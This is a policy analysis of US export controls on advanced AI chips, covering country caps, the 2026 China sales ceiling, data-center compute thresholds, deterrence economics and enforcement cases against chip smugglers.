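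Even a perfect count of the chips licensed for each country would not have shown who was diverting them. If American officials had learned that a Chinese laboratory had 5,000 smuggled H100s, they would have had to look for suspects in the license files, which contained the buyers' names and purchase orders. BIS gave access to this kind of information as a reason for requiring licenses worldwide, and it would have had the same files without any limit on quantity.

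### How small orders could add up to a second allocation

The most obvious gap in the country caps was the exemption for small orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, because BIS did not count these chips against the country's allocation.

Thirty buyers that each used their full exemption for one year would have received 807,000,000 TPP, slightly more than the country's whole allocation of 790,000,000. Because the exemption renewed each January while the allocation had to last three years, ten buyers could have reached the same total by using their full exemption in 2025, 2026 and 2027.

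BIS attached safeguards to the exemption. The regulation treated all companies under the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a firm could not multiply its limit by opening subsidiaries. Sellers had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and the exemption did not cover resale within the country. Each buyer had to certify that it had not used up its limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days after shipping. BIS required advance notice only for shipments of about 3,200,000 TPP or more, roughly 202 H100s. *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, gave the exemption its own code in electronic export filings, which would have helped officials add up the shipments.

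With these records, BIS could have caught a careless buyer that ordered too much in its own name. They would have been less useful against a smuggler who set up ten companies with different owners on paper. Each company could honestly certify that it had stayed within its limit, and BIS would have had to discover that the same person controlled them all. A smuggler could also have kept each shipment below 202 H100s, and BIS might then have received the certificate only after the chips had left for China.

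The exemption makes more sense in light of BIS's other aim, which was to stop any one buyer from building a giant cluster. The agency described small orders as far below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models, and 1,700 chips in each of thirty unrelated companies do not form a large cluster. But smugglers can ship the chips from all thirty companies to the same data center in China, and the limit was too generous to prevent that.

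The Institute for Progress proposed cutting the limit to 200 H100s. It would then have taken about 250 buyers to match the country allocation in one year, or about 83 a year for three years. Running that many front companies is much harder than running ten. The proposed limit is also almost the same as the quantity at which sellers already had to notify BIS in advance, so BIS would have been licensing orders it expected to hear about anyway. But more of the honest buyers would have needed licenses, and their chips would have used up part of the country's allocation.

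### The case for the caps

BIS argued that the risk of theft or diversion existed everywhere, even with an approved buyer in an allied country, and was greatest for the most advanced systems. It expected the allocations to limit diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status.

The caps were also meant to give companies and governments an incentive to cooperate. A company that wanted 60,000 chips in Brazil could not get them under the ordinary allocation, so it had a strong reason to accept inspections and report regularly on its chips. Governments had a similar reason to offer assurances. But this incentive worked only where demand exceeded the cap. In a country whose companies wanted only 5,000 chips in total, they had no reason to apply for more, and a smuggler would have found plenty of unused allocation there.

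Some arguments for the caps were more about where AI is developed than about smuggling. Harithas (2025) observed in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that data centers tend to go where power is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer financial incentives. These places may not share American priorities, and the United States cannot easily shield them from Chinese influence. The Biden administration likewise wrote in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it was essential not to move the technology offshore. BIS added that a slower spread would give officials time to understand the dangers of each generation of models before the largest clusters appeared around the world.

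These are reasonable grounds for limiting how much computing power any one country or company has, and a quantity limit does so directly. Penalties for diversion would not, because a company that builds a huge cluster in the Gulf for its own use has not diverted any chips. The defenders' case is therefore stronger if a government worries about where AI is developed than if it only wants to keep chips out of China.

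Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, defended the rule as a way to use the American lead in chips to shape how AI spread abroad. The lead matters because a middle-group country that could buy equally good chips elsewhere would have little reason to accept the terms. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reports that several prominent technology firms criticized the rule for holding back American business without solving the security problem, while other AI companies publicly supported it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the rule but wanted BIS to lower the limit for the small-order exemption because of the risk of smuggling.

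### A rule that never took hold

The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it. The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that deadline. According to the Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commerce Department claimed the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new regulation. Mondaq adds a second objection, that the rule would have damaged diplomatic relations.

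The caps stayed in the regulations for another 18 months but had no practical force. During that time, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), sellers needed licenses for about 40 countries, as well as licenses that depended on where a buyer was headquartered. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying, when it deleted the rule, that the rule "has never been enforced".

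No country ever reached its limit, so all claims by supporters and critics about the caps' effects are predictions. Officials never learned whether the caps would have stopped smugglers, like other buyers, from getting chips, or whether smugglers would have moved to a neighboring country or split their orders among front companies. They also didn't learn how many companies would have accepted inspections in return for more chips.

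## The quantity limits in the rules of 2026

The Trump administration abandoned the country caps but set other numerical limits on AI chips. In January 2026 BIS capped lawful sales to China. In November it set a threshold for how much computing power a foreign data center can supply to restricted companies without a license. Neither rule limits the total number of chips that a country such as Malaysia or Brazil may import.

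A number in a rule is a cap if BIS refuses, or presumes it will refuse, anything above it, but not if exceeding it only triggers a review. The 2026 regulations contain one cap by this definition, the ceiling on sales to China. BIS can create others by writing quantities into individual licenses.

### The ceiling on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, an aspect of performance that TPP does not measure. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, qualifies. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, though its TPP of 20,919 is just below the limit. The B200, at 36,000, is far above it.

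For each product, the applicant must show that the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The U.S. total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application.

Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American customers and 350,000 to China:

- American shipments: 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15,832,000,000 TPP.
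- Ceiling for China: half of that, 7,916,000,000 TPP, or 500,000 H200s.
- Room left for new licenses: 500,000 − 350,000 = 150,000 H200s.

If American customers take another 200,000 H200s before the next application, the ceiling rises to 600,000. Because the comparison is between quantities of the same product, counting chips gives the same result as counting TPP.

This ceiling works differently from a country cap under the AI Diffusion Rule. It depends on all American shipments since the product's launch, so it can rise but never fall, and it will stop rising when American customers move on to newer chips. Each product also has its own ceiling. If AMD had shipped 200,000 MI325Xs to American customers, China could receive 100,000 MI325Xs on top of its H200s. A chip designed only for the Chinese market, as the A800 and H800 were, would have a ceiling of zero because it would have no American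 shipments.

BIS explained that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A ratio suits that aim better than a fixed number would. But it gives little indication of how much computing power in China would be dangerous, and if American demand for the H200 were very high, the rule would allow very large exports.

BIS could still approve an application that exceeds the limit or fails another condition, but it would review it under the older policy of presuming denial. The regulation also does not specify whether an applicant has to count other exporters' sales of the same product. Nvidia knows roughly how many H200s it has sold, but a server builder applying to export some of them would know only its own sales. Otherwise the count should be manageable, since the exporter supplies the figures and BIS expected only about 100 more applications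 a year.

Another condition may limit exports before the 50 percent ceiling does. Exporters must certify that filling Chinese orders will not delay any American order for their advanced chips beyond normal lead times. They must also certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users. Under a strict reading, a shortage of Nvidia's newest chips in the United States could halt its H200 exports to China even when they are well below the ceiling.

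### Testing, customer screening and the tariff

The more lenient review covers only chips exported from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports and for shipments to China from other countries. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can send them to China under this policy.

An independent laboratory there checks the chips' performance. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale, and it may test a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. The test can stop a seller from passing off a more powerful processor as an H200, but it does not show who will use the chip.

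BIS also relies on information about the customer. The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and secure its building. If the buyer plans to rent out computing power, the applicant must list the intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer must also prevent users not covered by the license from accessing models trained on the chips. BIS has said it will routinely check these statements by whatever methods it sees fit, but much of the evidence will be inside Chinese data centers.

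The policy treats a Chinese company's overseas branches more harshly than its head office. If Tencent wanted H200s for a data center in Shenzhen, BIS would review the application case by case, but it would presume denial if Tencent wanted the same chips for a data center in Singapore. This makes some sense if officials fear that chips in third countries are harder to count, but it is odd if their main concern is what Chinese companies can do with the computing power.

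The United States also charges a 25 percent tariff on eligible chips that enter the country on their way to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On a chip with a customs value of $30,000, the tariff would be $7,500. The tariff does not limit quantity, because a buyer who pays it can still order as many chips as its license allows. It makes lawful chips more expensive, but smugglers who buy in a third country avoid it.

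### How many chips have reached China

Few H200s reached mainland China in the policy's first ten months, and Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible.

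The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. The allowance is a true cap because a license covers only the quantity it states, but it is generous. One Chinese company could receive twice as many H200s as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to all of Brazil's unapproved buyers over three years. All ten companies together could buy 1,000,000 H200s if each had the full allowance and American customers had received at least 2,000,000.

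By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in recent months, so the mainland had probably received tens of thousands. Beijing has restricted imports because it wants Chinese companies to use domestic processors.

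Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped these shipments, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports. She did not explain why or say whether they would resume.

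The sales figure and the count of stored chips are hard to reconcile. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, an implausibly low price for an H200. Nvidia may have booked many of the sales in another quarter or not booked them yet, or the estimate of the stock in Hong Kong may be too high.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so H200s stored there presumably count toward the 50 percent ceiling already. If 600,000 have arrived under license, American customers must have received at least 1,200,000 for the exports to comply. Chinese companies may be unable to run most of the chips in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the city lacks the power supply for them.

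None of this is good evidence on whether the American ceiling works. No public data show that exporters reached it, and Beijing's import restrictions kept most of the chips out of use anyway. Those restrictions also weaken one possible benefit of licensed sales. A large legal supply should lower the premium that Chinese companies pay smugglers, but only if those companies can use the chips.

### Country licenses without a quota

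News reports in early 2026 described a draft scheme for licensing AI chips worldwide, with stricter requirements for larger orders. The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 does not tie requirements to order size. BIS instead ended the worldwide license requirement left over from the AI Diffusion Rule and went back to requiring licenses for particular countries, about 45 in all.

Besides the restricted countries, the list includes many countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which BIS keeps because of concerns about national security and missile technology. The table shows how BIS reviews applications for AI chips and is based on A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

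| Destination | Is a license needed? | How BIS reviews applications | Numerical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and Macau, H200-class chips or weaker | Yes | Case by case, if the January conditions are met | 50% of American shipments |
| Restricted countries, all other cases | Yes | Presumes denial | None |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer is US-headquartered | Case by case | None |
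| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless every recipient is on an approved list | Presumes approval | None |
| Other listed countries in groups D:1 and D:4 | Yes | Presumes approval | None |

Sellers can generally supply other countries without a license, unless the buyer belongs to a restricted company or the chips are going to a data center above the November threshold.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows how far the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has moved away from country caps. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, unapproved buyers in the UAE would have shared the standard country allocation. BIS eased its controls for the country on July 10, 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. It now presumes approval for most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE. The seller does not need a license if the buyer and all users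 are on a list of approved entities, as Legal 500 explains.

Neither the presumption nor the list limits quantity. A ceiling on the UAE's chips would have to come from the terms of individual licenses or from an agreement between the two governments. Saudi Arabia, which US rules place in group D:4, also has a presumption of approval, but no list of exempt buyers. BIS has thus chosen which Gulf companies to trust instead of setting a published total for each country. The November controls on data centers still apply to the UAE, so an approved operator in Abu Dhabi may need a license if it rents enough computing power to Chinese companies.

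BIS reviews applications for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil more strictly than those for the Gulf. The license requirement covers shipments to and within these countries, so a Malaysian company needs permission to sell its servers to a neighbor. Officials consider the effect on American security, how well the country runs its export controls, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and BIS has warned that it may also act against governments that tolerate evasion.

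The requirement applies whatever the chips are for. BIS abolished the AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders along with its country caps, so a Brazilian university may need a license even for a single server. This makes buying a few hundred chips harder than it would have been under the Diffusion Rule. Buying 60,000 may be easier, because BIS can approve the whole order regardless of how many chips other Brazilian buyers have received.

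American companies get different treatment. An American cloud provider can import chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license, whatever the quantity, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. According to the National Law Review, it has to give:

- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parent companies
- the destination and any additional users
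- the product, its TPP and its export classification
- the quantity and the date of the sale.

These reports and its own license files will give BIS most of what it needs to keep a running total of computing power for each of the five countries. It could use that total to notice when a country's imports rise suspiciously fast, or to set a cap later. But the reports describe sales, so they will not show whether a chip is still in the same data center a year later.

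The exemption rests on the assumption that American-owned buyers are less likely to divert chips. This gives smugglers a reason to set up a company in the United States and buy through it. The supplier has to report the buyer's ultimate parent, which makes a crude version of this scheme risky, but a careless seller could still fail to notice that the stated owner is false.

### The 12 million TPP threshold for data centers

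Country licenses do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a country such as Japan, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a worldwide license requirement for shipments to data centers that give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. In the legal text, BIS calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips, following an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

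The threshold equals the combined TPP of just under 758 H100s, close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA repeats from TechCrunch. An operator could therefore rent out at most 757 H100s to restricted companies without exceeding it. The maximum is much lower for newer chips, at 333 B200s or 222 B300s. Four of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks are within the threshold, but five exceed it.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption was more than twice as large. But the exemption's limit applied to all the chips a buyer received, whereas the new threshold applies only to the computing power that restricted companies can use. A data center with 100,000 H100s could stay below the threshold if it rented 700 of them to Chinese customers.

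If the operator rented 800 chips to Chinese customers, its suppliers might need licenses for all the advanced chips it bought later. The license requirement covers advanced chips destined for such a data center, and BIS's description does not limit it to the machines that Chinese customers use. Many operators will probably prefer to keep their Chinese customers below the threshold. For these operators, the threshold may work much like a cap, even though BIS has promised to consider applications above it case by case.

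An operator with several sites has to consider them together if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Suppose that an operator has three sites and rents 300 H100s at each to Chinese companies:

- One site: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600 TPP, well below the threshold.
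- Three linked sites: 3 × 4,749,600 = 14,248,800 TPP, above it.

The operator needs a license under this provision if it connects the sites so that they can share work, but not if they run separately. This distinction fits BIS's aim of preventing the training of advanced models, since training one large model requires many chips working together. It is less useful against a company that wants to run finished models for customers, because that work divides easily among separate sites.

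Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves restricted companies from the rest. Some may do so to keep their records clear, but others may cut links between sites mainly to stay below the threshold.

The threshold also does not count the total that one Chinese company rents from unrelated operators. A company could rent 750 H100s from each of 20 independent data centers, or 15,000 in all, without any operator passing the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption had a similar weakness, but splitting rentals may be easier than splitting purchases because the customer does not need a front company for each one. Chips spread across 20 data centers would be less useful for training than a single cluster of 15,000.

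The rule is less clear about how the operator should count several Chinese customers at the same site. WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive, which suggests one total for all of them. The rule's introduction refers in one place to access for "an entity", which might suggest a separate count for each. If ten Chinese customers each rented 400 H100s, the operator would be far above the threshold on the first reading and below it on the second. Operators can ask BIS to clarify this until the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

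Under BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule, chips can need a license even below the new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. For example, a small data center with 600 H100s might rent 400 of them to one Chinese company. The rental totals 6,332,800 TPP, far below the threshold, but the customer uses more than half of the site, so on that reading the chips would have needed a license anyway.

The new requirement also covers indirect access. If a company in Dubai rents chips in Thailand and uses them to train a model for a Chinese customer, that computing power counts. BIS also applies the rule to changes in how chips are used after delivery. An operator that bought its chips for local hospitals and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a license once it crosses the threshold, even if it had no part in importing them. Unlike the license requirement for the five countries, this one has no exemption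 for data centers that American companies operate.

It does exempt "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The chips must do nothing else for the restricted company, and software that generates text, images, audio, video or computer code does not qualify. Someone also has to report the arrangement to BIS. Under those terms, a company such as ByteDance could rent any number of chips to recommend videos. The same chips could run other programs at night, so the exemption depends on whether operators can tell what their customers are doing.

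Data centers that already served restricted companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. After that, those without a license face "future export restrictions", which would presumably cut them off from new chips. The deadline applies to operators that supply a "significant" volume, a term BIS did not define for this purpose. A&O Shearman and WilmerHale both think it probably means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Operators must have the license by the deadline, not just an application, and Legal 500 notes that BIS has not said what will happen to those still waiting for an answer.

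## How penalties deter firms, and when they do not

The only published cap in the 2026 rules is on sales to China, so it is mainly the fear of punishment that keeps buyers elsewhere from passing AI chips on. How much they fear it depends on what they stand to lose, which is often much less than the law allows the government to take.

### When an offense stops paying

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay that first appeared in 1968, is the standard economic account of deterrence. The economist Gary Becker assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to do better from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. If an offense brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad as losing f dollars, the offender's expected utility is

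p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U converts money into well-being. For someone who cares only about the average result, the sum simplifies to Y − p × f. The offense therefore stops paying when

p × f > Y

In words, the chance of punishment times its size has to exceed the gain.

A government can raise p × f by catching more offenders or by punishing more severely the ones it catches. Larger fines require no extra investigators, but in Becker's model, if offenders enjoy taking risks, a larger fine deters them less than an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that offenders generally responded more to the chance of conviction than to the sentence, which in the model means that they enjoyed risk. If chip smugglers are similar, heavier fines will deter them less than the increase in p × f implies.

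The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties for breaking the chip controls. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, a willful violation carries a criminal fine of up to $1,000,000 and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines, which Congress capped for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $300,000 figure rises with inflation, and Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives it as $374,474 for 2025. It did not change in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented publication of the price index used for the adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

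Twice the value matters more for a large order of AI servers, and the flat amount matters more for cheap goods. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) reports that BIS settled with a Californian company over 18 violations in April 2026. The company had sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List. Twice the value of those sales is about $800,000, but 18 violations at the flat rate come to $6.7 million. BIS set the penalty at $1.7 million and suspended it.

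The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that Peters, an enforcement official at BIS, thinks the current fines are too low. U.S. Senators Kennedy and Kim have introduced a bill, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, that would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1,200,000 or four times the value of the transaction.

### A reseller's calculation

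An invented example shows how much difference these amounts make. Suppose that a reseller in a third country buys chips for V and can sell them in China at a markup of m. If nobody catches it, the reseller gains m × V. If officials intercept the shipment, it loses the chips, worth V, and pays a fine of 2V. Diversion stops paying when

p × 3V > (1 − p) × m × V

which rearranges to

p > m / (m + 3)

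At a markup of 50 percent, the chance of being caught has to exceed 0.5 / 3.5, or 14 percent, to deter a reseller. If the reseller has no money to pay the fine, it loses only the chips. The condition then becomes p > m / (m + 1), where p is the chance of being caught and m is the markup, so the threshold at the same markup rises to 33 percent.

The table shows the chance of being caught needed to deter a firm at other markups, and the effect of the fine the two senators propose.

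| Markup in China | Fine of twice the value | Fine of four times the value | Fine cannot be collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 4% | 17% |
| 50% | 14% | 9% | 33% |
| 67% | 18% | 12% | 40% |
| 100% | 25% | 17% | 50% |

The 67 percent markup comes from the earlier example, in which a $30,000 chip sells for $50,000 in China. Doubling the maximum fine would lower the chance of detection needed for deterrence by about a third in most rows. It would not further deter a reseller that cannot pay, because such a company already ignores most of the existing fine.

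The example's assumptions favor the government in several ways. One is that officials seize the chips before the reseller delivers them. If they learn of the sale a year later, the reseller has already made its profit and can lose only the fine, so at a 50 percent markup the chance of being caught has to exceed 25 percent for the fine to deter it. If the reseller also cannot pay the fine, it has no financial reason to stop even when detection is certain.

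BIS also settles most cases for less than the maximum fine, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. If the fine is half the value of the goods, the chance of being caught that would deter the firm in the original example rises from 14 percent to 25 percent. Delay weakens the threat further. For a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a $100 million fine paid in five years is equivalent to about $62 million today.

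The example may understate deterrence because it assumes that BIS calculates the fine from the reseller's cost. If BIS uses the price in China instead, the fine is 50 percent larger, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the reseller falls to 11 percent. Becker's method also leaves out shame, legal bills and the loss of suppliers, which can hurt an established business more than the fine.

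### Companies that cannot pay

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes one smuggler's $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, and another order worth $103 million. The maximum fines would be twice those amounts, or $240 million and $206 million. CNAS suggests that BIS could use such penalties to fund more enforcement.

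Whether a penalty deters diversion depends on who would owe it. A large server builder could pay $240 million, but a trading company set up for one deal could not pay most of it. Its owners can make sure of this by withdrawing the profit after every sale and closing the company when officials start investigating. If the company and its bank accounts are in China, the United States may collect nothing.

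Prison is the usual punishment for people who cannot pay a fine, since they can still lose their freedom. Becker pointed out that prison is expensive. A fine moves money from the offender to the government, while a prison term does the offender serious harm and also makes the public pay for guards and buildings.

Prison also becomes less effective as deals grow. Suppose a smuggler who cannot pay a fine considers a likely prison sentence as bad as losing $5 million. On a $10 million purchase with a 50 percent markup, the smuggler can gain $5 million or lose $15 million, so a 25 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter. On a $100 million purchase, the possible gain is $50 million and the possible loss is $105 million, so the chance of being caught needed to deter rises to 32 percent, hardly less than with no prison term. Courts can pass longer sentences for larger schemes, but only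 up to the legal limit, and only on people whom American officials or their partners can arrest.

Against small intermediaries, seizing the chips therefore matters more than the size of the fine. So does holding responsible a company further up the supply chain that can pay.

### Who is liable, and what they have to know

The chip designer, the server builder, a distributor and a shell company may all have played a part in selling a smuggled server. Each is responsible for its own part, but the government has to prove different things against each.

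A company that exports without a required license can owe a civil fine even if it made an honest mistake. Applied Materials paid the maximum fine even though its staff had misunderstood the rules. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors have to show that the offender acted willfully.

Some sales needed no license, including most sales to Malaysian-owned companies before November 2026. If the customer then sent the servers to China, the builder was generally liable only if it had known of the plan. The export regulations define knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer knowledge when a company consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them.

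The Cadence case shows that a company cannot defend its exports by claiming that its sales department did not know what its legal department knew. Cadence's lawyers had noticed signs that one customer was an alias of a Chinese military university, and they worked to end that relationship, but the company kept exporting to an associated customer. According to Miller & Chevalier, BIS treated those exports as a separate violation under a provision that forbids companies to proceed with a transaction when they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

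Chip designers are the hardest to hold liable under this standard. When Nvidia sells chips to a server builder in the United States or Taiwan, it may not know which company will own them a year later. The distributor and the shell company are closest to the diversion and the easiest to prove a case against, but they are the least likely to be able to pay.

The law also does little about buyers inside the United States. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, points out that American firms need a license to export certain chips, while Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy them freely (FDD 2026). Prosecutors can bring export charges against someone for sending the chips abroad, or conspiring to, but not for using them. A smuggler can therefore do much of the preparation legally.

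### Strict liability for large sellers

Governments could hold large sellers strictly liable for chips that end up in China, meaning the sellers would pay whether or not they knew. US law already applies strict liability to a company's own unlicensed exports, so the proposal would extend it to what customers later do with the chips.

The main argument for doing so is that it shifts the fine from companies that cannot pay to companies that can. It would also remove the advantage of not asking questions. Suppose a builder sells $1 billion worth of servers in a region, customers divert 1 percent of them, and officials detect a fifth of the diverted servers. If the fine is twice the value of the detected servers, the builder would expect to owe $4 million under strict liability, and it would make financial sense to spend up to that amount to prevent the diversion. If officials instead had to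 prove knowledge, and could do so in only one case out of ten, the expected fine and the most worth spending on prevention would both fall to $400,000.

Large sellers can also prevent diversion in ways that BIS cannot, such as refusing an order, visiting the data center, withholding repairs, or putting conditions on their distributors. CNAS wants chip companies to strengthen their checks and require their distributors to do the same. Strict liability would give the companies a reason to do so without BIS having to specify each check.

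There are serious objections to fining sellers for any diversion, regardless of fault. A seller can investigate a customer thoroughly and still be deceived, and many people think it unjust to fine a company that did nothing wrong. Sellers would also avoid honest customers that are expensive to investigate, such as a new university laboratory in Indonesia. Some would try to avoid fines by selling through distributors with little money, so the original seller would have to remain liable after resale. And a seller that expects to be fined for any diversion has less reason to report a diversion to BIS.

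How many customers sellers would turn away depends on their profit margins. Assume again that officials detect a fifth of diversion and the fine is twice the value. A builder that keeps 10 percent of the sale price would refuse any customer it thought more than 25 percent likely to divert the goods:

0.10 / (0.20 × 2) = 0.25

A designer that keeps 70 percent of the price would expect to pay 40 percent of it in fines even if the customer was certain to divert the chips, so the fine alone would never make the sale unprofitable. The fine would have to be 14 times the value of the sale to make the designer as careful as the builder. Selling to a known smuggler would still be a crime, but strict liability with fines at today's level would probably influence builders and distributors much more than designers.

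The case for it is therefore strongest where a large builder sells directly to a data center that the builder can inspect. BIS could reduce the fine for a seller that kept good records and promptly reported its suspicions. This would address some of the complaint about fairness and preserve the seller's reason to come forward, but it would also bring back some argument over what the seller should have noticed.

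BIS already gives credit for voluntary disclosure. After Bosch reported itself, the Justice Department declined to prosecute, and Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) notes that timely disclosure can earn meaningful credit even in cases involving semiconductors and China. In Becker's formula, the discount lowers the penalty (f) but raises the probability of punishment (p), since officials learn of violations they would otherwise miss. The discount works best for companies that think they are likely to be caught anyway.

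### What companies have paid

Four large cases from the past decade, none over AI chips, give an idea of the penalties that solvent companies face. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, sent American technology to Iran. Seagate sold hard disk drives to Huawei, Cadence sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, and Applied Materials sold chipmaking machines to SMIC, a Chinese foundry that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2020.

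| Company | Conduct | Penalty agreed | Amount | Value of the goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | 2010 to 2016 | March 2017 | $892 million, plus $300 million suspended | $32 million (American goods sent to Iran) |
| Seagate | August 2020 to September 2021 | April 2023 | $300 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cadence | 2015 to 2021 | July 2025 | $140 million | $45 million |
| Applied Materials | After December 2020 | February 2026 | $252.5 million | $126 million |

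The penalties varied widely relative to the value of the sales. Cadence paid about three times the value of its exports, but only $95 million of that went to BIS, and the rest settled the criminal case. Applied Materials paid exactly twice the value of its exports, the maximum for a civil fine. Seagate's penalty was the largest of the three in dollars but only 27 percent of the value of the drives. BIS could in principle have asked for $2.2 billion.

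Seagate's fine is the most useful example for understanding deterrence, because the company kept selling to Huawei after its two main competitors stopped. If a company in that position made a 10 percent net profit on the sales, a fine of 27 percent of their value would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above 37 percent. Seagate's actual profit on the sales may have been higher or lower. BIS also let Seagate pay in quarterly installments over five years, which made the fine lighter still.

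ZTE settled about seven years after its conduct began and about a year after it ended. Seagate settled about a year and a half after its conduct ended, and Cadence four years after. Applied Materials reached its agreement about five years after BIS listed SMIC. These delays are short for complicated investigations but long for the chip business, where a company can release several generations of products before it learns the penalty for selling the first.

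In addition to the fines, BIS required audits at Applied Materials and imposed a suspended denial order on the company, according to Mondaq. Seagate also received a suspended order. If either company breaks the terms, BIS can bar it from trading in goods under US export jurisdiction, which would be far worse than another fine.

### The prosecutions over AI chips

In the AI chip cases, by contrast, most defendants are individuals and small companies, and most of the allegations are still untested. The Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

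| Case | Amount at issue | Period | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | Not given | October 2022 to July 2025 | Two people charged, August 2025 |
| Front company in Florida | $4 million in payments from China | September 2023 to November 2025 | Four people charged, November 2025 |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million in chips | October 2024 to May 2025 | Company and owner pleaded guilty, October 2025; two others charged |
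| Orders in the names of Thai companies | $170 million order | From May 2023 | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| People linked to Supermicro | $2.5 billion in servers | From October 2023 | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |

Hao Global is the clearest example of a small intermediary that officials caught. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that the company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted smuggling and unlawful exports. The government seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, less than a third of the $160 million in chips at issue. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison and his company a fine of up to twice the gross gain, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's document of the same title.

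Two other men in the investigation had not been convicted when the U.S. Department of Justice announced the case. Prosecutors allege that one of them directed discussions about a false story that might persuade officials to release chips they had detained. He faces up to 20 years in prison, and the other man faces up to 10.

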